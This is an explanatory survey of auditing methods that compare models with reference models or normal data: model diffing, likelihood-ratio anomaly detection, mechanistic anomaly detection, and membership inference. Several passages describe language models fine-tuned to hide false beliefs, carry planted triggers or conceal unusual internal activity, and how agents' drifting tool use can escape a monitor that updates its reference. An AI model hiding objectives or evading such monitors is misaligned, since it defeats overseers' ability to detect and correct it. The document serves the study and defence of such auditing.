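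An AI agent with this information and five questions to each model identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the information did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. Most of the tests compared a fine-tuned chat model with the original chat model, but the agent did about equally well when the reference was the earlier base model, which had not yet been trained to chat. Chat training added a large difference between the two models, but the traces of the narrow training were still readable.

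This success may depend on how artificial the models were. Their training documents nearly all concerned one subject, so a model could improve its predictions by favoring that subject everywhere. To test this, the researchers removed the average difference from the fine-tuned models. The models then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, but two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better. For comparison, the researchers removed the difference between two of the base model's activations on real text. They rejected random directions as the reference because the model may hardly use them, in which case removing almost anything else would look important.

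The traces faded when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. When the mix was half ordinary text, none of the agents could reliably identify the purpose of the training. Broad training, such as teaching a model to chat, left few traces or none. A test that works on narrowly trained models may therefore fail on the models that companies release.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the models' outputs. At each position in ordinary web text, they listed the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most, then counted how often each token was listed. The most frequent tokens revealed the subject of the training more clearly than activation differences did. This held for every mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data they trained on, up to a ratio of two to one.

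Kocher and colleagues also tested a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold, and then hide, 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, and "chocolate" was among the top tokens. They matched tokens to at least a third of the beliefs. However, some of the matches were common words such as "math" and "Tech", and the 52 beliefs cover so many subjects that some could match by chance. Counting the matches for an unrelated fine-tuned model would show how many to expect by chance.

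The choice of text also affects what the comparison reveals. On Spanish and multilingual text, it turned up words for colors, which pointed to a false belief about answers in Spanish. On mathematics problems, it revealed a false belief about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who used only English web text would probably have missed both.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had the same difficulty with complete answers. They gave pairs of models 1,000 real user requests and had a language model describe how the answers differed. This worked about as well as a more complex method based on feature dictionaries. Neither method detected that fine-tuning had taught one model to assume that the user was a woman, because few of the requests brought out this assumption. Both methods correctly reported that the model wrote shorter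 and less detailed answers, but this was only a side effect of the fine-tuning.

Their results for a model trained on risky financial advice show how easily dilution could hide a dangerous change. The description "gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice" always identified the right model when it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of requests. The fine-tuned model's answers were also shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

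Even a perfect comparison with the base would include such side effects, because it would capture everything that fine-tuning changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* says that earlier comparisons of this kind fail to isolate the unusual behavior auditors look for. It proposes keeping only the dominant direction of the change in the model's weights, or amplifying the difference in outputs. A developer could instead fine-tune a second copy of the base on similar data without the suspect material. If that copy also wrote short answers, comparing the two fine-tuned models would cancel out the answers' length but not an assumption about the user's sex.

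## Anomaly detection and the choice of what counts as normal

Anomaly detection uses a set of normal examples as its reference, rather than a second model. The examples can be images, fragments of DNA or records of a language model's internal activity. Every new case differs from them in some way, so a detector also needs a rule for which differences matter.

### Likelihood as a measure of normality

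Detectors that flag improbable inputs often rely on a generative model, which learns from the normal data how likely every possible input is. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed this approach failing a test that looked easy. A model called Glow, trained on a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles called CIFAR-10, assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 photographs 3.46, where a lower number means a more likely image. Each image has 3,072 color values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

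The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of generative model. Averaging five models did not help. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers, so the effect occurred in only one direction.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the data. The two sets of photographs have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. If a model has learned a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, then data with mean 0 and variance v have an average log-density of −0.92 − v/2. That is −1.42 for the data the model was trained on and −1.04 for data with a variance of 0.25, so the unfamiliar data look more normal even though the model fits its training data perfectly. An input equal to the average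 everywhere gets the highest density. In the experiment, images of a single color averaged only 0.59 bits per dimension.

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attribute the problem to the complexity of the images. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed file size was −0.90 or stronger. The two explanations overlap, since images that vary little also compress well. Le Lan and Dinh proved that even a perfect density depends on how someone chose to record the data, so better training would not necessarily solve the problem.

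Flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones can improve detection, but it misses anomalies whose likelihood is average. When Serrà and colleagues tried this with Glow, the AUC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.845, but the AUC for photographs of celebrities' faces fell from 0.621 to 0.458.

### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an input as a mixture of background, such as the black area around a digit, and meaningful content. They train a second model on copies of the normal data in which each pixel or letter has a fixed chance of being replaced at random. This damages the content but leaves the general statistics of the background roughly intact. The score is

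score = log p(input under the normal model) − log p(input under the background model)

and a low score marks an anomaly. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels out. These invented log-likelihoods show how:

| Image | Normal model: background + content | Background model: background + content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (normal) | −800 − 1,000 = −1,800 | −800 − 1,300 = −2,100 | 300 |
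| Digit (anomaly) | −200 − 900 = −1,100 | −200 − 890 = −1,090 | −10 |

The digit has the higher likelihood under the normal model because most of it is empty, but the clothing has the higher score.

Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor in place of the background model. Their score is the number of bits the image needs under the normal model minus the size of its compressed file, and a high score marks an anomaly. A compressor that needs L bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of 2^(−L), so this is also a likelihood ratio, with the sign reversed. Both groups tested the same type of generative model on two of the same tasks, and their remedies did about equally well:

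| Normal data | Anomalies | AUC, likelihood alone (Ren) | AUC, perturbed background | AUC, compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.929 |
| DNA of known bacteria | DNA of bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 | |

Ren and colleagues still had to choose how much to perturb the data. They tried three rates on the clothing model with two kinds of practice anomaly:

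| Practice anomaly | AUC at 10% | AUC at 20% | AUC at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of letters | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.795 |
| Clothing images with 2% of pixels randomized | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.856 |

More perturbation improves detection of the letters but worsens detection of the damaged clothing. One likely reason is that a background model trained on lightly perturbed clothing predicts lightly damaged clothing especially well, so the ratio singles those images out. Ren and colleagues consider the settings easy to tune, since settings chosen only on the damaged clothing still gave an AUC of 0.958 on handwritten digits. But the same settings gave an AUC of 0.414 on letters, which means the detector tended to rate letters as more normal than clothing.

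For DNA, the AUC rose from 0.551 at a perturbation rate of 1% to 0.763 at 20%. With too little perturbation, the background model is an over-constrained reference: it is nearly a copy of the normal model, so it cancels the content too. Adding a suitable penalty on large weights in the background model almost removed the dependence on the rate, with AUCs between 0.764 and 0.775. That does not seem to be a general solution, because *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports that no single perturbation worked on all the datasets it examined.

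Serrà and colleagues describe their score as free of parameters, but the user must still pick a compressor. These are their AUCs with Glow:

| Normal data | Anomalies | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Faces | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Other photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

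They suggest that better compressors give slightly better detection. FLIF is the most modern of the three, but JPEG2000 beats it in two of these four rows and does no better than chance in another.

*Resultant* (2024) points out that the correction can also make detection worse when the normal data are simpler than the anomalies. If normal images compress to 2 bits per dimension and anomalies to 3, subtracting the file size moves the anomalies' scores 1 bit per dimension closer to those of the normal images. The AUC can still improve, because the subtraction also reduces the variation within each group. For TinyImageNet photographs, which are slightly harder to compress than CIFAR-10 ones, the correction raised the AUC from 0.663 to 0.716 with Glow but lowered it from 0.642 to 0.589 with the other generative model.

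### What each background model treats as an anomaly

Particle physicists use a likelihood ratio to search for new particles, which would produce extra collisions whose measured mass lies near one value. Nachman and Shih (2020), in *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation*, estimate how common each combination of other features is among collisions in a narrow range of masses. They divide this by the expected density, which they interpolate from collisions with neighboring masses. Without a new particle, the ratio should be close to 1 everywhere. In a simulated search, the method increased the statistical significance of a signal by a factor of up to 7.

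Suppose a certain combination of features appears in 2% of collisions at neighboring masses and 3% of those in the range under study. The ratio of 1.5 makes these collisions suspicious, but a detector based on density alone could rate them as highly normal, because individually they may not be rare.

| Reference | What the detector flags |
|---|---|
| None (density alone) | Inputs that are rare on the scale used to record them |
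| Model trained on perturbed normal data | Inputs that lack the finer patterns of normal data |
| File compressor | Inputs that the compressor describes unusually well compared with the normal model |
| Collisions at neighboring masses | Inputs that are more common than the neighbors predict |

Even a good background model can fail on some kinds of novelty. *Lelliottia*, one of the newly discovered bacteria, is genetically close to the bacteria that Ren and colleagues used as normal data. Their ratio detected it with an AUC of only 0.535, while a group of 20 classifiers trained to tell the known bacteria apart reached 0.866. Across all the new bacteria, however, the ratio did better than the classifiers.

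### Whether a model produced its output in the usual way

A language model can give an ordinary-looking answer for an unusual reason, such as a hidden trigger in the prompt. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag these cases from what happens inside the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) defines the task relative to a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which the model behaves normally. The detector must determine whether a new output came from mechanisms that also operate on the trusted set or from one that does not. An input doesn't qualify for the set just because the model answers it correctly, since the model might have reached that answer in an abnormal way.

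Researchers often test such detectors on "quirky" models, which they train to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses Alice's easy questions as the trusted set. It summarizes the model's internal activity on each question as a list of numbers x, and scores new questions by their Mahalanobis distance from the trusted ones:

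distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average over the trusted set, and Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose two numbers each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) fits this correlation and has a distance of 2.1, while (2, −2) goes against it and has a distance of 8.9.

Keenan and colleagues do not use the activity directly. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how well each altered model predicts the original model's outputs. When two outputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. An output whose loss correlates only weakly with those of the trusted set is suspicious. They compared this method with four detectors based on internal activity, using small language models with planted triggers:

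| Planted trigger | AUC, Mahalanobis distance | AUC, best of the four activity-based detectors | AUC, Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fact the model must infer from the prompt | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed phrase, in a model trained to hide its unusual activity | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The improvement is large, but the method takes about 12 seconds per input on a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the others. The trusted inputs and the harmless test inputs came from the same collection of chats, so the table does not show how the method treats new kinds of harmless inputs.

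### A trusted set that is too narrow

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that earlier detectors had partly been responding to the name in the prompt. If every trusted prompt contains "Alice", any other name is new, whatever the model does with the question. They therefore trained models with 16 names for each behavior. The trusted set used easy questions and four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used hard questions and the twelve other names of each kind. In all but one dataset, detection by Mahalanobis distance became harder or no easier.

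No detector worked for every model and task. These are AUCs averaged over detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | (did not learn the faulty rule) |

In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test. This harmless difference may help explain the near-chance result, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the questions on city populations had a similar reversal and the detectors still did well on Mistral.

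AUC can also hide false alarms on hard questions, because it compares Bob's hard questions only with Alice's. Suppose typical distances are 10 for the trusted questions, 30 for Alice's hard ones and 40 for Bob's. The AUC could be close to 1, but a threshold of 15 would flag almost all of Alice's hard questions as well as Bob's. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to flag, say, 5% of the trusted set. The false-positive rate will stay near 5% only if later harmless inputs resemble that set. Their method also responds to novelty. In an image classifier, unfamiliar images formed groups well away from the normal ones.

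A narrow trusted set is an under-constrained reference because it can still differ from the test questions in ways such as difficulty. Broadening the reference can help. On Mistral, the best detector that could also use unlabeled test questions had an average AUC of 0.936, compared with 0.852 for the best detector limited to the trusted set. *Renormaly* (2026) studies a similar problem in image defect detection, where a change in how the images are taken makes normal items look defective. Rebuilding only the reference recovered most of the lost performance.

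Rebuilding the reference can correct a shift that is the same for every image. Suppose normal items measure 0 and defective ones −3, and a new camera adds 2 to everything. Normal items are now 2 away from the old reference of 0, while defective ones are only 1 away, so the normal items look more anomalous. With a new reference of 2, the distances are 0 and 3. Rebuilding cannot fix a change that varies from image to image in the same direction as the defects.

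### A trusted set that already contains the anomaly

Keenan and colleagues added triggered images to the trusted set of an image classifier. The AUC of one version of their method fell from 0.997 to 0.988 when these images made up 1% of the set, and to 0.878 at 5%. Images with a different trigger had no effect even at 5%, because they involved a different mechanism. The set's contents seem to matter more than its size, since the same version reached 0.988 with only 50 clean trusted images.

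Keenan and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates realistic levels of contamination, but that may be too optimistic for subtle anomalies. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a way to detect customers who try to copy a language model by collecting its answers. The detector compares batches of queries with a pool of harmless ones. When 1% of the pool came from attackers, it still caught every batch made up entirely of attack queries, but its detection rate for batches with only 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% or 10% of the pool was contaminated, clean batches also began to look anomalous because they no longer matched the mixed reference. Contamination can therefore cause both missed anomalies and false alarms.

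Statistical corrections deal mainly with the false alarms. If a detector compares a new case with 99 trusted ones and none scores as high, the p-value is 1/100. If someone may have replaced up to four of the 99, four of the original cases could have scored as high, so a cautious p-value is 5/100. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025) proves that corrections of this general kind work, but they require an upper limit on the number of contaminated cases, set in advance. They also make p-values larger, so they cannot recover missed anomalies. If five of the trusted cases are examples of the anomaly and score at least as high as the new case, its p-value is at least 6/100 even before correction.

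Contamination can also build up gradually when a detector keeps updating its reference. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulates AI agents whose tool use slowly changes, and compares their behavior with their recent history. The anomaly score peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 within 38 steps, although the agents had not returned to their earlier behavior. It fell because the changed behavior had become part of that history. A detector with a fixed reference would avoid this, but it would also keep raising alarms after a harmless change such as a new camera. To decide whether to update the reference, the developer needs evidence from outside the detector about whether the change is harmless.

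## Memorization and membership tested by retraining without the document

A developer who wants to know whether a model depends on one training document can train a counterfactual model without that document and use it as the control. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most researchers instead compare the model with a substitute that requires less, such as an earlier checkpoint, and the results depend heavily on which substitute they choose.

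Counterfactual memorization is how much better a model predicts a text when trained on that text than when trained without it. Membership inference is the related task of working out whether a given document was in a finished model's training data. Privacy researchers call a membership test an "attack" because an outsider could use it to learn, for example, that a hospital trained a model on a particular patient's record.

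### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the definition from earlier work on classifiers:

memorization of x = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

They measured performance as the share of tokens a model predicts correctly from the preceding text. Retraining once per document would be impractical for a large collection, so for each of three collections they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document is in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300, so they could score every document with the same 400 models.

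In the news collection, an old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, which means that training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. A report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Automatically generated notices about stock options scored only 0.04, because a model not trained on one notice could learn its wording from many near-copies. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

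A low score therefore does not mean that the model cannot recite the text. The score also depends on how much data the researcher leaves out. Suppose a model predicts 90% of a text's tokens if it has seen at least one copy and 40% if it has seen none.

| Other copies in the collection | Score when each model trains on a random quarter | Score when only this copy is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 points | 50 points |
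| 1 | 37.5 points | 0 |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 0 |

If the document has one other copy, three quarters of the models trained without the document also lack the copy, so most of the effect remains. If it has ten, nearly every model was trained on at least one copy of the text. Both references are over-constrained for testing whether the model has memorized the text at all, as with the reprinted article in the publisher's example.

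### Why a low loss is weak evidence of membership

The simplest membership test flags any text the model predicts well. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* that this confuses membership with difficulty, because some examples have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. For example, a standard software license is easy to predict for any model that has read other licenses.

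Early attacks on language models corrected for difficulty with rough references, including the text's compressed size, a lowercase copy of the text and a smaller model's likelihood. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses models trained without the text. In its simpler form, the attacker computes the mean and standard deviation of those models' scores for the text, then checks how far the target's score lies above the mean. These invented log-likelihoods show the difference:

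| Text | Target model | Mean of reference models | Standard deviation | Target's lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software license | −0.50 | −0.52 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Unusual poem | −3.00 | −3.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 |

A test of raw likelihood would flag the license, while LiRA would flag the poem.

LiRA can require hundreds of reference models. In a study of image classifiers, Rita and colleagues tried using similar images instead, scoring both these and the image in question under the target model alone. The similar images can't be too close to the image in question, because a model that has memorized a photograph also responds to a near-copy as though the copy had been in its training data, so comparing the two hides the memorization. Scoring the similar images under an early checkpoint, from before the model had memorized much, reduced this problem.

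A fair test of any attack also needs members and non-members that differ only in membership. Many language-model benchmarks separated them by date, and classifiers that never query the model outperformed the published attacks on several of these benchmarks.

### Repeating an official training stage

In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues avoided that problem by deciding membership themselves. Their model, OLMo 2 1B, has a billion parameters, and its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the training data and many checkpoints. After pretraining on 4 trillion tokens, the official recipe continues with a stage of 50 billion tokens called mid-training. The researchers repeated this stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with documents of their own:

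1. They collected documents, mainly papers from arXiv (an online archive of research papers), Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange.
2. They formed 7,814 pairs, matching documents by source, length and how well the model predicted them before the stage began.
3. They flipped a coin for each pair, inserted one document into the training data and held the other out.
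4. They scored both documents under the new model and under the official one.

The official model is the counterfactual, because it started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same data except at the replaced positions. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of new documents in which the inserted document appeared once. To check that these documents were new, the researchers searched the data from both training stages for shared passages of 40 words or more.

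Inserting a document raised its log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats per token relative to its partner, or about 2% more probability for a typical token. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. How useful this small effect is for detection depends on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed to detect training on a collection |
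|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.519 | 1.4% | |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Official run with another random seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

Without a reference, likelihood barely distinguishes members from non-members, because it mostly measures difficulty and the member and non-member in each pair are equally difficult. The best statistic using only the target model reached 0.566. Using the earlier checkpoint as the reference helps a little, but subtracting its score does not remove anything the model learned from the rest of the stage.

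The run with another seed used the same data in a different order and was almost as good a reference as the exact counterfactual. On documents that neither official run contained, the two runs differed by 0.0001 nats per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. Random variation in training is therefore a minor obstacle for an auditor. Obtaining the data is a much bigger obstacle, because this reference used exactly the official data and few commercial developers publish theirs.

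### One document or a collection

A test that catches 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate is far too weak to support an accusation about a single document. If an auditor screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 are members, the test will correctly flag about 8 members and wrongly flag about 1,000 non-members.

A collection is much easier to test than a single document. The difference between partners averaged 0.0221, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. Averaging over 13 pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.0309/√13, or 0.0086, so the expected average is about 2.6 standard deviations above zero. That gives the test 80% power at the 5% level. However, the pairs must be matched, and most publishers don't have comparable articles that the developer is known to have left out.

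The 3.8% also depends on which non-members are used to set the threshold. Banaei and colleagues first used one threshold for all sources. Non-member arXiv papers had the highest scores, so they largely determined it. Using a separate threshold for each source raised the share of members caught to 16.5% overall, with 52.0% for StackExchange posts and 5.5% for full arXiv papers. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised the overall share to 31.4%. The researchers added these analyses after fixing their plan, which makes them weaker evidence than the main comparison, but they show that short, formulaic posts can be much easier to identify than papers.

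### Papers that gained without being in the data

The held-out documents also became more likely under the new model. ArXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, Wikipedia pages 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066. Banaei and colleagues call this spillover. ArXiv papers made up about 90% of the inserted text, so the new model probably became better at predicting research papers in general. Differences in hardware and software between the two runs may also have contributed.

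For arXiv papers, the matched partner removes the spillover as follows:

| Paper | Gain over the counterfactual model (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Inserted | about 0.065 |
| Held-out partner | 0.042 |
| Difference, due to insertion | 0.023 |

Using only the first row would overstate the effect of insertion almost threefold. The partner comes from the same source and is about equally difficult, so on average it benefits just as much from the other inserted papers. A coin flip decided which of the two the model saw, so they do not differ systematically in any other way.

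The exact counterfactual is therefore still an under-constrained reference for a question about one paper, because it lacks all 7,814 inserted documents when it should lack only that paper. Testing more papers does not correct this. When the researchers compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never seen with StackExchange non-members, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

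Spillover also makes individual documents harder to identify because it is uneven. The held-out partners' gains had a standard deviation of 0.0286, almost four times the variation between seeds. A better reference could therefore exceed the 3.8%. If every inserted document gained exactly 0.0221 and the only noise were normally distributed variation between seeds, the AUC would be about 0.98. Real gains vary between documents, so the actual AUC would be lower. Only someone with the full training data could build such a reference.

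### Repetition, forgetting and the study's limits

The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy of an arXiv paper to 0.7258 for 32. The share of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 41% for four and 79% for eight. These shares are rough because the threshold for each number of copies is based on only about 100 non-members.

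Documents inserted early and late had similar effects on the final model, even though the model forgot much of what it learned from the early ones. Intermediate checkpoints showed that documents from the first 4,000 of the 23,852 training steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect. Their peaks were higher because the model learns faster early in the stage, and this nearly offset the forgetting. After both models went through the official chat training, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell to 0.697.

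In one failed comparison, the researchers inserted some papers as text extracted from LaTeX, a typesetting format, but the held-out partners came from PDF files. The official model had trained on neither version, yet its likelihoods alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84. The test was partly measuring file format, so the researchers excluded these pairs from the pooled results.

The study covers one small model and one training stage, so the number of pairs needed could be quite different for a larger model or another training recipe. Each inserted document began at the start of a block of text that the model processes together, which may make it easier to detect than an ordinary training document. The search may have missed short or heavily paraphrased overlaps with the earlier training data.

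### Separating memorization from learning the task

Fine-tuning makes counterfactual comparisons cheaper, because the datasets are small enough to train on more than once. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, split a fine-tuning dataset into random halves and train one model on each with the same recipe. For a text in the first half, the score is

target reference advantage = log-probability under the model trained on the first half − log-probability under the model trained on the second half

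Both models can learn whatever the halves have in common, so that part cancels out of the score, leaving what is specific to the records in the first half. Averaged over many random splits, the score equals counterfactual memorization for models trained on half of the data. A single split requires only two models but gives a noisy estimate.

To see when models memorize, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues invented job applicants, each with a file of documents and a portal number. They used a hidden rule to compute the number from details in the file. When the rule was simple, the model learned it and memorized almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model could reduce its loss only by associating each number with the applicant's name and application ID. The files were identical in both cases, so the difficulty of the rule must account for the difference.

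They then used the score to prevent memorization, by penalizing the model whenever it gave a token more probability than the reference did. Whether this worked depended largely on the choice of reference. On student essays containing personal details, they used a reference trained on the other half, and the AUC of the strongest of four membership tests differed from 0.5 by at most 0.06, compared with a difference of 0.36 without the penalty. The worst reference they tried was the model before fine-tuning. It had not learned the task, so the penalty applied to everything the model learned from fine-tuning. This made the model less useful and hardly changed its memorization.

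Splitting the data can also miss memorized secrets that appear in both halves. For example, if records in both halves contain the same phone number, both models learn it and the score is close to zero, even if either model will output the number when prompted. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each secret appears in only one half, but a company with several records per customer cannot rely on that assumption.

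Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) use no second model in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. They divide a training text into a beginning and an ending, and compare the ending's probability after its real beginning with its average probability after beginnings drawn at random from the training data. Suppose "John Doe" has a probability of 0.6 after "The murder was committed by" and an average of 0.2 after other beginnings. The ratio is 3, which suggests that the ending is a common phrase. If the average were one in a million, the ratio would be 600,000, which suggests that the model has linked the ending to that beginning.

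In the largest OPT and LLaMA models studied, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an older definition counts as memorized were consistent with common text under this test. The share was about 40% even in a benchmark where each sequence occurs only once in the training data.

Tiwari and colleagues tested their ratio by training a small model 50 times, each time leaving out a different Wikipedia passage. The ratio's logarithm had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because both scores start from the same number, the log-probability of the ending under the full model. Subtracting two unrelated quantities separately from a third already produces a correlation of 0.5 between the differences if all three vary equally.

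A high ratio also doesn't establish memorization, because the ending may follow naturally from its beginning. "The capital of France is" makes "Paris" far more likely than a random beginning does, but the model learned this from thousands of documents, and removing any one of them would change nothing. Random beginnings are therefore an under-constrained reference for detecting memorization.

### The checkpoint from before fine-tuning

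Many attacks on fine-tuned models use the original model as the reference, since it is often public and needs no extra training. This reference can correct for difficulty very well. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, tested fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. On one set of photographs, the logarithms of the loss before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.989, so nearly all the variation between images came from something other than membership. Subtracting the earlier value gave an AUC above 0.99 on all three datasets.

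Results for language models are more mixed. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares the original model with a reference fine-tuned on other data from the same source. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports these shares of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Target model and data | Loss alone | Original model as reference | Reference fine-tuned on similar data |
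|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, CNN-DM | 3.4% | 27.0% | 41.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, MedInstruct | 25.6% | 8.2% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, Healthcare | 2.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B, CNN-DM | 2.0% | 19.1% | 39.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B, MedInstruct | 16.8% | 24.4% | 41.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B, Healthcare | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The reference that had learned the task worked better than the original model as a reference on CNN-DM and MedInstruct. Nothing worked on Healthcare. For LLaMA on MedInstruct, using no reference was better than using either one. Correcting for difficulty does not always help, because a reference adds its own errors, which can outweigh the variation in difficulty that it removes.

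Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, detect many more members using the original model as the reference by changing the statistic. They use only tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to rank first, because training changes little where the model already predicts well. They add up the increases in log-probability from the original model to the fine-tuned model at those tokens and divide by the total size of the decreases. For example, shifts of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3 give 0.9/0.3 = 3. On Wikipedia text with GPT-2, this ratio identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the average shift over all tokens.

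They also kept the statistic and changed the reference, in a smaller test on news articles with the larger GPT-2 XL:

| Reference | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL before fine-tuning | 0.895 |
| GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 0.864 |
| DistilGPT-2, a smaller model | 0.789 |
| Untrained model with random weights | 0.591 |
| The target itself | 0.500 |

These attacks do far better than the tests on OLMo 2, mainly because the conditions are easier. Ilić and colleagues trained on each of 10,000 short passages three times, while Banaei and colleagues inserted each document once into a stage of 50 billion tokens. Detection also depends on how the developer fine-tunes. When Ilić and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, the share of members detected in GPT-2 fell from 82.6% to 1.5% on news articles.

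Even the best of these references cannot tell whether a higher likelihood comes from memorization or from generalization, the effect of training on other texts. Ilić and colleagues write the shift at each token as the sum of the two, and comparison with the original model gives only that sum. Their non-members came from the same dataset as the members, so learning that kind of text affected both groups, and a threshold set on the non-members allowed for it. An auditor without such non-members could mistake generalization for membership, as the arXiv papers show. Errors also occur where the reference is unusually weak. In one test, the false positives were short non-members, averaging 94 tokens instead of 363, that the original model happened to predict poorly.

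A membership score also does not show which version of a text the model was trained on. In a follow-up to their failed comparison, Banaei and colleagues inserted the LaTeX version of papers, then scored both the LaTeX and PDF versions. The effect on the PDF version was about 35% as large as on the LaTeX version (confidence interval 10% to 53%). A small gain could therefore mean that the model trained on this exact text and retained little of it, or that it trained on a different version and retained more.

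The original model is a poor reference for documents in its own pretraining data. Both models have trained on those documents, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect the auditor is looking for.

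## Training-data influence scores checked against retraining

Influence scores estimate how removing a training example, or giving it less weight, would change a particular output of a model. They use the existing model because retraining it without each of millions of examples in turn would be impractical.

### The influence-function formula

The best-known estimate uses influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

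change in test loss without z ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, N is the number of training examples, and the test loss measures how badly the model predicts the output under study. From right to left, the factors are:

- ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on z, which shows how strongly z pulls on each of the model's parameters.
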